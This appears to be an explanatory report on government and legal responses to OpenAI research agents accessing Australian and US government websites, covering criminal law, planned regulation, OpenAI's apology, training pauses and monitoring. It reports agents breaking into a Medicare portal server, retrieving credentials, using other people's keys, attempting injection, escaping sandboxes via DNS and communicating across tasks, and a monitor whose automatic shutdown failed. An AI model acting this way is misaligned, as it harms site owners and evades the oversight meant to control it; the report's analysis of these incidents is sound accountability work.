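A company has no mind, so the Code sets out when a court may treat people's acts and intentions as the company's. The physical acts of an employee, agent or officer count as the company's if that person acted within the scope of their job or authority. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. A prosecutor could try to argue that it includes an AI agent, but lawmakers wrote the provision with people in mind, so it would be risky to base a criminal case on that argument.

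To prove intention or knowledge, the prosecutor must show that the company authorised or permitted the offence. Under the Code, the prosecutor can do this by proving that the board or a senior manager took part in the offence or allowed it, that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

Corporate culture is a prosecutor's most promising argument in this case. A prosecutor could argue that the missing safeguards and monitors, and the failure to act on what one team saw in May, are signs that OpenAI did not care enough whether its models stayed within the law. OpenAI could answer that these were engineering failures, and that poor monitoring of software is different from a culture of tolerating crime. Courts have rarely tested these provisions, so the outcome would be uncertain.

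The penalty for a conviction might be small. The maximum for the restricted-data offence is two years in prison, which for a company converts to a fine of about A$200,000. The attorney-general would probably have to consent to a prosecution, because OpenAI is a foreign company and its conduct seems to have taken place outside Australia. OpenAI would hold much of the evidence in the United States.

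#### Whether police became involved

It is unclear whether the government referred the matter to police. On 25 September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentioned a possible law-enforcement response. Information Age reported that several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. On 10 November, a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, but he did not answer directly.

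Politicians often avoid saying whether somebody should face charges, since prosecutors make that decision, so his silence is weak evidence. The government's interest in new offences is more informative because it suggests that ministers doubt the existing ones would work against a company whose model does something nobody asked for.

### Proposals for new offences

Burke said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded", adapting the excuse of a man who fires a gun and says he thought it was empty. The comparison fits the difficulty with section 478.1 fairly closely, because OpenAI did not know what its model would do, and that is close to a complete defence under the current offence.

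The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need to find a person who intended the break-in.

Australia already has an offence that works this way. Since 2024, a company has been liable under the Criminal Code if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament created the offence because managers could too easily avoid learning what was being done for them overseas. AI developers present a similar problem, although their ignorance is often genuine because they can't reliably predict what a new model will do.

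It is hard to apply the idea to AI because courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable. In a case like the Medicare breach, OpenAI's own admissions about missing protections would count against it. But a company could take every precaution known at the time and still have a model misbehave. If courts set the standard too high, developers might keep research out of Australia, or avoid looking closely for incidents that could incriminate them. If they set it too low, the offence would add little to the present law. The word "harmful" also needs a definition, because the Medicare breach did very little known harm.

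The review also raised the option of criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". These would depend on the new rules for AI companies and would punish a developer that seriously breached them, for example by hiding an incident it had a duty to report. They would suit the part of OpenAI's behaviour that section 478.1 does not cover, although a month's delay followed by voluntary disclosure might not count as egregious.

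Both proposals are at an early stage. The review recommended that the government "consider options" for criminal law reform, and by accepting that, ministers have promised nothing more. Any new offence would almost certainly apply only to future conduct, so OpenAI could not be prosecuted under it for its agents' unauthorised access in June.

### The planned AI safety law

The government has made firmer promises about regulation. On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies, which the government defines as the developers of the most technologically advanced models (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). The regulator does not exist yet. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) states that the government "has established" it, but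 Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that it depends on legislation. Information Age expects the government to introduce that legislation in 2027, though the government had set no date when it announced the regulator.

So lists six duties. Some would have mattered more than others in the Medicare case:

| Planned duty | How it bears on the Medicare breach |
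|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Would cover internal models like the one in the Medicare run, which a law on released products would miss |
| Identify and reduce major risks from models | Could have obliged OpenAI to act on the warning signs it saw in May |
| Notify the government of cybersecurity incidents | Would have applied once OpenAI found the breach in August |
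| Allow independent assessment of models | Might have revealed the agents' persistence, if assessors could test internal models |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | Would have given outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to, with little direct effect on the breach |
| Adapt to changing standards as technology develops | No direct bearing |

The notification duty has received the most attention, but it would have had a limited effect on the 83-day delay because OpenAI appears to have had nothing to report for the first 54 days. The duty to maintain security controls might do more good if the regulator interprets it as requiring companies to monitor their training runs as well as secure their offices and servers.

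Ministers have said that companies must notify the government "rapidly" but have not set a limit in hours. The review recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound" reports, and suggested that they cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. If the law covered only successful intrusions, a company could keep quiet about failed attempts, as OpenAI at first did about the AIHW. A duty to report misaligned behaviour would be harder to avoid, but it could produce thousands of reports about trivial matters unless the regulator set a sensible threshold.

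Australian rules currently require mainly the organisation whose system an intruder has entered to report the incident. Owners of critical infrastructure, for instance, must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. These rules work badly when only the intruder's developer knows about the incident, and the planned law would cover such cases.

How the law would apply to a training run in another country is less certain. The duties would cover companies that operate in Australia or want to, so the government's main leverage over OpenAI would be the company's Australian business. A large fine or the loss of that business would matter to OpenAI, but the announcement did not say how large the "significant penalties" would be. A developer with no Australian business could ignore the regulator, and its agents could still access Australian websites.

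The AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessment, a much larger role than it had in September. It would need access to models that companies have not released, because a test of the public ChatGPT would have revealed little about the internal model that entered the portal.

#### How much the breach changed

The government was already planning to regulate AI when the breach became public. In July, according to So, Albanese had spoken of a more interventionist approach, citing national security and the speed of the technology. PM&C's terms of reference, published on the day of the announcement, refer to Australia's "AI Standards" as work in progress. The wider bill also covers matters unrelated to the breach, such as renewable energy for data centres and copyright protection.

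In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 set them aside and relied mainly on existing laws. Albanese moved back towards regulation in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had entered the portal but before anyone in the government knew about the breach, so the breach cannot have caused the change.

The breach affected what the law would contain. On 25 September, The Straits Times reported that new laws might include mandatory reporting of breaches. By 10 November, the government had committed to mandatory notification, with a regulator to enforce it. Ministers might have reached the same position anyway, but the Medicare case gave them an easily explained example. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the effect as reinforcement, which fits the dates better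 than the idea that the breach prompted the law.

### Reactions to the plan

Calls for regulation began as soon as the breach became public. On 24 September, The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) reported experts' demands for urgent action. When the plan came out in November, the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* called the legislation "world-leading", which is premature because nobody has seen the bill. OpenAI said it was studying the recommendations and would work with the government on the drafting.

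The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wants the government to set requirements for the people who will test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive asked where those people were in the plan. The society has an interest in the matter because its members would like the jobs, but the concern is reasonable. The people who best understand how advanced models behave mostly work for the companies that build them, often at salaries a public agency can't match. The review suggested secondments and exchanges with AI companies, which would help with recruitment but would also mean that some of the officials supervising OpenAI had recently worked there or hoped to.

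Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI. She argued that the country needs to attract the computing power companies use to train models, and that its copyright arrangements are the main obstacle. The review makes a milder version of this argument, recommending that AI companies be encouraged to do research, training and safety work in Australia to increase the government's leverage over them.

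Arabia is right that inspectors can more easily examine a data centre in Sydney than one in Texas, and that a company with billions of dollars of equipment in a country has more to lose there. But "only" is too strong. Countries routinely regulate imported cars and medicines without hosting the factories, because they control who may sell to their citizens. A government that competes for data centres may also become reluctant to punish the companies that build them.

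Her argument also bears on a copyright dispute that began before the breach. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each urged the parliamentary inquiry into AI to reconsider Australia's ban on training models on the country's creative content without permission, Reuters reports. The planned bill would protect that content, so the companies whose cooperation the government wants on safety have a strong reason to oppose another part of the same legislation. The governing Labor Party lacks a Senate majority and will need other parties' support to pass the bill. Any delay over the copyright provisions would also delay the duty to report incidents.

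## How the US government responded

US agencies responded to the September disclosures with short assurances that OpenAI's agents had done no harm. Members of Congress were already demanding answers from OpenAI about a separate incident, the Hugging Face intrusion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also already investigating the company. Prosecutors would struggle to use the main US hacking law against OpenAI for anything its agents are known to have done on US government sites.

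### What the agencies said

The Education Department's website was the only US government site that agents are known to have tried to break into. A department spokesperson said on 25 September that its "system operations reviews" had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases", according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

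Cable and colleagues told the department about the attempt the same day. If nobody had warned it earlier, its staff had hours to check what had happened in June. That is long enough to confirm that a site works and its figures are intact, but probably not to study 200,000 requests. An operations review also sounds more like a routine check than a forensic investigation, though the spokesperson may have used the term loosely. The finding is still believable, because the outside researchers also concluded that the attempt had failed. It is unclear whether the department noticed any of the traffic at the time.

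Elliott and Huo reported that the SEC and the Commerce Department also said the agents had exposed no private data. The SEC has good reason to check OpenAI's more detailed assurances against its own logs, because it also holds information that traders could profit from before it is published. In 2016 hackers broke into its filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make more than $4 million.

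The Commerce Department's answer covers the data but not the agents' possible use of other people's keys. If the agents did use them, the Census Bureau could cancel those keys and tell their owners, but it is unclear whether it has.

The role of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian federal agencies defend their networks, is also unclear. If an incident may have compromised a system or its data, CISA's guidelines require the affected agency to report it within one hour of its security staff identifying it. Reporting is voluntary if the agency finds no such effect. The Education Department found no impact, so it could probably choose whether to tell CISA about the attempt. The SEC could make the same choice about agents that had read its public pages.

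That is a sensible way to keep trivial reports out of CISA's queue, but it works less well for AI agents that visit many government agencies in a few months. Each agency sees some odd traffic that does no damage, and only an organisation that hears from all of them can tell that the traffic is part of a pattern. In this case Transluce, which is outside the government, found the pattern.

### The warnings in August

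Former officials had warned that such an incident could happen, as DiMolfetta noted when the news broke. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reported their warnings on 10 August, drawing on interviews at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. One anonymous former federal chief information officer compared the risk to telling a dog to hunt in the yard without closing the back gate.

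Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said an agency might use advanced AI to test its own defences, and the AI might accidentally enter a neighbouring system. Others pointed to old networks, poorly separated agency systems, and contractors whose staff work on both federal and commercial systems. Ellen Boehm, an executive at the security company Keyfactor, put the odds of a federal incident comparable to the one at Hugging Face at "seven out of 10".

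Most of the people interviewed for the article work for companies that sell security products or advice, so they had an interest in warning of danger. But they were right that federal sites would be targeted too. Agents had already tried to break into the Education Department's site almost eight weeks before the article came out, though the public did not know.

But the agents went straight to public websites to look for published facts, a different route from the one most of the experts had in mind. No contractor's network or security test was involved, and there is no evidence that the agents moved from one government system to another. Boehm predicted that a US agency would suffer an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but none is known to have done so. The Medicare breach is closer to what the experts feared, because that agent got from a public page to a server's internal files.

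The interviewees mostly rejected the idea that AI agents had made existing security practice obsolete. The Education Department case supports their view. The agents tried a technique that is more than 25 years old and that any competent developer knows how to defend against, and it failed. The volume of requests was new, with one attack hidden among a very large number that looked ordinary.

Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, said agencies should use separate controls that make forbidden actions technically impossible, rather than rely on instructions, which an agent can get around. Agencies can put such controls on agents they run themselves, but if an agent runs on OpenAI's computers, they can only secure the server it visits.

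The government may also be able to reduce the trouble agents cause by giving them an official way to fetch data such as census tables, so that they have less reason to use someone else's key. Nextgov/FCW reported that the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, was preparing a hackathon to connect AI systems to agency data, using only sandboxes and no restricted data.

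### Letters and a hearing in Congress

The known letters from Congress to OpenAI were sent before the disclosure about US government sites. House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in August about agents that had escaped from tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, demanded answers from Altman after a New York Times report on the Hugging Face intrusion, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). Blumenthal could not have known that OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare breach that same day.

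Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened his own inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", Kapko reported on 10 September in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions and asked for documents and policies by 1 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incidents involving the SEC and the Census Bureau six days before that deadline, so it could have covered them in its reply, but it is unclear whether it did.

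ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) pointed out that Blumenthal and Hawley's separate demands showed concern among senators in both parties. In 2025 the two had together introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems, partly for the risk that people might lose control of them. The bill mainly concerns systems that developers want to release, so it might not have covered the internal models in the June runs.

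The Senate held a hearing in the week after the disclosure. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified there about Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any senator mentioned the access to government sites, or whether anyone in Congress has introduced a bill because of it.

Congress had good reasons to concentrate on the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face is an American company, and Altman said on 25 September that the intrusion was "still the most severe event we've seen". But Congress also oversees federal agencies and could ask them questions that OpenAI can't answer, such as whether any of them had noticed the agents.

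### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

On 4 October, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, President Donald Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, the Associated Press had reported that Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

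News that agents had accessed federal websites may have contributed to that change of tone. But the Hugging Face intrusion and the Medicare breach were more serious and had also been in the news, and Trump had other reasons to take an interest in AI, including competition with China. The task force followed the disclosure, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the two were connected.

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The disclosure of 25 September therefore cannot have prompted the investigation. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, a request broad enough to cover the access to government sites. But Anthropic has no known connection with those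 incidents, so the FTC's interest was evidently wider.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought the FTC could treat a break-in by a company's agent as such a practice. The advantage is that the FTC does not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

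The activity on US government sites would make a poor case under that test, because it is hard to find a consumer it substantially harmed. The best candidates are the people whose access keys the agents used. A deception case would depend on what OpenAI had told its customers, for example whether it had promised safeguards that it did not have. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. If it wins, it gets an order telling the company to change its behaviour, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

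### Could prosecutors use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Its most relevant offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, and obtaining information from it. Lawyers were asking how the law applied to AI agents before the access to government sites became public. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raised the question in August about the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's incidents. The question is more complicated for the US government sites because the data was public and the one known attack failed.

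#### Intent

At the Senate hearing, Ohm proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession. A US company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so OpenAI would be liable for its agents' crimes on the same terms if they counted as employees.

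Ohm's test gives different results for different government sites. An employee who copied company filings from SEC.gov onto a forum would have acted oddly but legally, while one who sent an injection attempt to the Education Department could be in serious legal trouble.

However, as in Australia, prosecutors would need to show that a person had the required intent. Johnson notes that no human at OpenAI directed its agents to hack anyone. The Justice Department's guidance also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, said he would not turn to a CFAA charge for such hacks under current law. He doubted that an amendment would necessarily help, because such laws are meant to be technology-neutral.

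Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, disagreed. Kajunju argued that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they could, and that later incidents are at least "knowing".

That argument is weak for the June activity, which came before the Hugging Face intrusion. The warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in May do not amount to such knowledge under US or Australian law. The argument would be stronger for anything OpenAI's agents did after July, but even then, knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is closer to recklessness than to intent. The CFAA punishes reckless damage only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

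#### Public data

Courts have moved towards treating access to a site as unauthorised only when the visitor gets past a barrier. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had taken money to look up a number plate, because he was entitled to use the database even though he had misused it. The court compared the question of authorisation to whether a gate is up or down. Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly describes the usual hacking case as one in which someone gets past a login screen or exploits a flaw in the code.

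Anyone can open the filings published on SEC.gov. In 2022 a federal appeals court said that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably does not apply to pages anyone can open, in a dispute between LinkedIn and a company that copied LinkedIn members' public profiles. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also generally avoided charging people just for breaking a website's terms, so prosecutors are unlikely to be interested in agents that only broke a site's usage policy.

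The agents' use of other people's access keys at the Census Bureau and the FBI is harder to classify. Requiring a key restricts access, and using someone else's password to get into a private system can be a crime. But a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that it was a federal crime to use someone else's key to get tables that were available free with the right one.

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is an early test of how the law treats agents. Amazon sued in November 2025 over an agent that shops on its site for users. The case concerns who can authorise access when an agent acts for someone else, according to Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied to Agentic AI*. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using the agent this way, according to the lawyer Zefang Wu. By August, however, lawyers were interpreting a decision in the case as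 favourable to the makers of agents. It may matter whether the user's device or the AI contacts the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026). On this reading, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives site owners little protection against unwanted agents.

That distinction was of little use to OpenAI. Perplexity's users had Amazon accounts and had asked for help with their shopping. The agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation runs had no customer whose permission they could rely on, and they worked from OpenAI's own systems.

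#### Attempts that fail

The CFAA punishes attempted offences in the same way as completed ones, so OpenAI could not defend itself simply by pointing out that the injection attempt on the Education Department's site had failed. If a person had made the same attempt, it would probably have counted as a serious step towards a crime.

But in US law an attempt requires intent to commit the crime, not just carelessness, so the failure does not make prosecutors' main difficulty easier to overcome. They would also have to show that the attempt was aimed at access the department had not allowed, even though the table the agents were querying was already public. Their best argument is that the department let visitors choose figures from a menu but did not let them give its server instructions.

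The agents also tried code numbers in order on that site, a method that has led to a prosecution before. In 2010 two men used a program that guessed ID numbers in web addresses to collect about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T's website. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, under the CFAA. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The judges also noted that nobody had shown the program broke through a password gate or similar barrier. The Education Department's figures are a weaker basis for a charge, because the department wanted people to have those figures.

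The CFAA fits the Medicare breach better than anything the agents are known to have done on US sites. The law can cover a computer in another country if its use affects US commerce or communications, and the Medicare agent got past a control and took non-public files. A US prosecutor would also get evidence from OpenAI more easily than an Australian one, but proving intent would still be the obstacle.

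### Why Australia did more

Australia set up a taskforce, reviewed its own conduct and promised a law with a regulator to enforce it. The simplest explanation for the difference from the US response is that an agent broke into an Australian government server and is not known to have broken into an American one. The Australian government could also complain about a long delay, and its prime minister chose to announce the breach himself. In the US, the company and a non-profit made the announcements, and the agencies only had to respond.

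Australia's response to its milder incidents supports this explanation. Marles played them down as normal access to public information, much as the Commerce Department did with the census data. Without the Medicare breach, Australia's response might have resembled the American one.

Policy probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two governments' responses. Albanese was already moving towards regulation before his government knew about the breach. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), although he had said earlier that month that he didn't mind guardrails. He made the November 19 remark four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, which hit an American company. This suggests a break-in at a US agency would not necessarily have led him to promise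 a law like Australia's.

US authorities can compel American companies such as OpenAI to hand over documents under existing law, as the FTC has done. Australia has had to rely largely on OpenAI's cooperation to learn what the company's agent did, so it has a stronger reason to make reporting compulsory.

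## OpenAI's apology, evidence to Parliament and changes to its research

OpenAI apologised in a blog post on 28 September (29 September in Australia) and again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. It also cut its research agents off from the live web. If it had done this before June, they would not have reached the Medicare portal. Its new monitoring would probably have detected the breach but might not have stopped it. By December, OpenAI said it had made its main technical changes, but there was little public sign of the help it had promised Australia.

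### The apology

The apology covered both the agents' conduct on the sites and OpenAI's own response, in particular its 29-day delay in notifying Services Australia.

In the account of the breach that Gibson reproduces, OpenAI acknowledged that the model lacked the full safeguards of its public products, but did not explain why a model doing desk research had to run without them. It also did not explain what the credentials were for, or why it had earlier told Services Australia that it had no evidence the agent had accessed any.

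OpenAI also worded its statements about permission carefully. It wrote that the model took actions "that we had not authorised it to take", but under Australia's Criminal Code the permission that matters is the server owner's, not OpenAI's. Kwon's opening statement to the hearing, which Bot Mutiny quotes, was weaker still. He said the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to", which could also describe harmless actions that nobody had asked for.

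### What OpenAI offered Australia

OpenAI promised dedicated support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defence, and an Australian task force to make recommendations based on the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The company also said it would work with Australia on how AI developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents.

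The money was to come from a US$1 billion global fund that OpenAI had announced more than three weeks before the apology. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026) describes the fund as a subsidy for access to Daybreak, which lets organisations use OpenAI's models in their own defences. The Queenslander reports that Australia would get its share as credits, and that OpenAI had so far used the fund mainly in the United States.

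Such credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they bring it new government users. They could still be useful to agencies, because one of OpenAI's models has already found a flaw in a Services Australia server and an agency could reasonably expect such models to find others. But the agency would have to give a close look at its weaknesses to a company whose agent had just broken into a government system, and some agencies may prefer another supplier.

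The task force is separate from the government's own. The Queenslander says the task force would use Australian expertise, but its value will depend on who chooses the members and whether they can see OpenAI's records. If they have only the company's published account, they could not add much to it.

### Kwon's evidence

Kwon appeared before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

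Asked about the delay, Kwon repeated the apology's explanation that OpenAI had wanted more of the facts first. He added that the situation was new and that the company had since learned to pass on even partial information. Novelty is a poor excuse for OpenAI, because although an AI agent's break-in was new to Services Australia, OpenAI had already faced the problem of telling a victim. It had taken public responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion only about three weeks before its security team recorded the Medicare breach.

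Kwon conceded that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. The best argument for a legal duty to report is that another company might stay silent in the same position. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said the same, though this committed them to little because the government had not yet settled the details.

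He also described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sound, because criminals can use agents too. But the simplicity of the attack is a reason to criticise OpenAI as well as the portal's owner. A well-known kind of attack should be among the easiest for a developer to spot in its agents' activity, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find this one.

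Pearlman reports that Kwon committed OpenAI to notifying affected parties immediately, giving them regular updates, monitoring the training of new models more closely, and reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. The earliest scans in Transluce's dataset of suspected agent activity also date from that month.

Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. That works out at about US$3 an hour per chip, so most of the money is probably going on computing rather than staff. OpenAI's models are helping with the search, so an agency waiting to hear whether it was affected depends partly on how well one OpenAI model can detect misconduct by another. Kwon said the company had found no cybersecurity events involving Australian websites apart from the incidents already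 public.

He also said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to preventing misalignment had risen substantially to a "low double-digit percentage". This claim is hard to assess without knowing the earlier figure and what OpenAI counts as alignment work.

Anthropic's Dave Orr told the committee that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Pearlman took this as an implied criticism of OpenAI. The claim is less impressive given that Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police.

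#### Altman's absence and the harder questions

The head of the inquiry said on 27 September that it had called two chief executives, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). A day later, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither would attend, and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel a chief executive who lives in California.

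Pearlman accepts that sending someone as senior as Kwon showed OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but argues that Altman would have drawn more attention and done more to persuade the public. Kwon read a short statement to reporters before the hearing and took no questions. Altman had addressed the UN Security Council less than two weeks earlier, so his absence understandably looked like avoidance. But the committee probably missed little information without him, because someone who had read the record of the Medicare run would have been a better witness on the breach than either executive.

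In an opinion piece the next day, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, called it "disappointing" that committee members had not asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh himself appeared on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not given the committee those questions beforehand.

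Walsh's criticism was fair, though Duniam also had a point. OpenAI had said eight days before the hearing that its agent retrieved credentials, but in the reported exchanges no one got Kwon to explain what the credentials were. One member, Andrew Hastie, asked him for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI. It is unclear whether OpenAI later sent the committee any written answers.

### Keeping agents off the live web

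OpenAI said in the apology that it had added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and blocked live internet access "in these research environments". Agents there now read stored copies of web pages.

The block mainly protects other people's websites, because an agent cannot attack a server through a stored page. It would also have prevented the aggressive requests to US government sites, if OpenAI's agents sent them and the block worked.

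The block may also make some tasks harder, because the stored pages may lack the figure an agent needs. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, so an agent given an unanswerable question may look for a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI could reduce this risk by checking that the stored pages contain the answer before setting a question.

In October OpenAI went further and described an "offline world" for training and evaluating its most advanced models.

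### The second training pause

On 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. It attributed the pause to a newer incident that did not involve a government. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) mentions the government sites in its headline because of the earlier disclosure.

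On Sunday 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline was working on an information-search task. It found that it could still reach the service that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the agent's internet access to a configuration error and describes the access as limited.

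The escape did no known harm, but it was an embarrassing failure because OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks from late July and announced tighter security on 18 August. It was the first time since that announcement that OpenAI had acknowledged one of its models getting onto the internet without permission. As in the Medicare run, the model was doing a research task, not a hacking test.

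Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote during the pause that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (inference is the ordinary running of a model). The word "remains" suggests that OpenAI had stopped the models before it told the public. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a slightly narrower pause, covering training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run with improvements to the model's alignment.

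OpenAI set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for weaknesses). OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. Condon reports that the company also expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day of its apology, three days after the announcement. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI had needed a safety case in June, it would have had to explain in writing why agents with web access would not access other people's servers without permission.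 The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this was not yet a firm commitment.

On 23 October, four weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI used its strongest models as the attackers in its red-teaming, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. At the same time, the company disclosed a flaw in widely used software, which it may well have found through the red-teaming.

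These findings suggest that the testing was serious, since agents had used both unauthorised internet connections and shared message boards before the Hugging Face intrusion. They also show how many gaps remained after the August improvements. Such a test finds only the weaknesses that today's models can find, but OpenAI will use the same environments to train more capable models.

### Would the monitoring have caught the June activity?

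OpenAI says in the apology that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review. The company published no test results with that claim, but the escape on 20 September, eight days before the apology, was an unplanned test of much the same system.

Under rules OpenAI announced in August, software monitors models' reasoning and tool use and checks their internal computations for warning signs. The company halts a run if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

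TechSpot reports that on Sunday 20 September the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, about two hours longer than the 30-minute rule allowed, before someone stopped it by hand. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had worked.

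OpenAI claimed only that its monitoring would detect the activity and alert someone, and the episode therefore supports that claim. Running commands on a government's server is also a more obvious warning sign than sending questions to a chatbot. The attempted hack of a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend may be a counterexample, if OpenAI's agents were behind it.

Even a shutdown at 30 minutes might have come too late to prevent the Medicare breach, because an agent can list files, read settings and write a test file within minutes. Detecting the breach would mainly have let OpenAI warn Services Australia the same day instead of in September.

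A convincing test would replay the June run, along with other attacks the monitor's designers had not seen, and count false alarms as well as detections. A monitor that flagged every unusual request would catch everything, but staff would soon stop reading its alerts.

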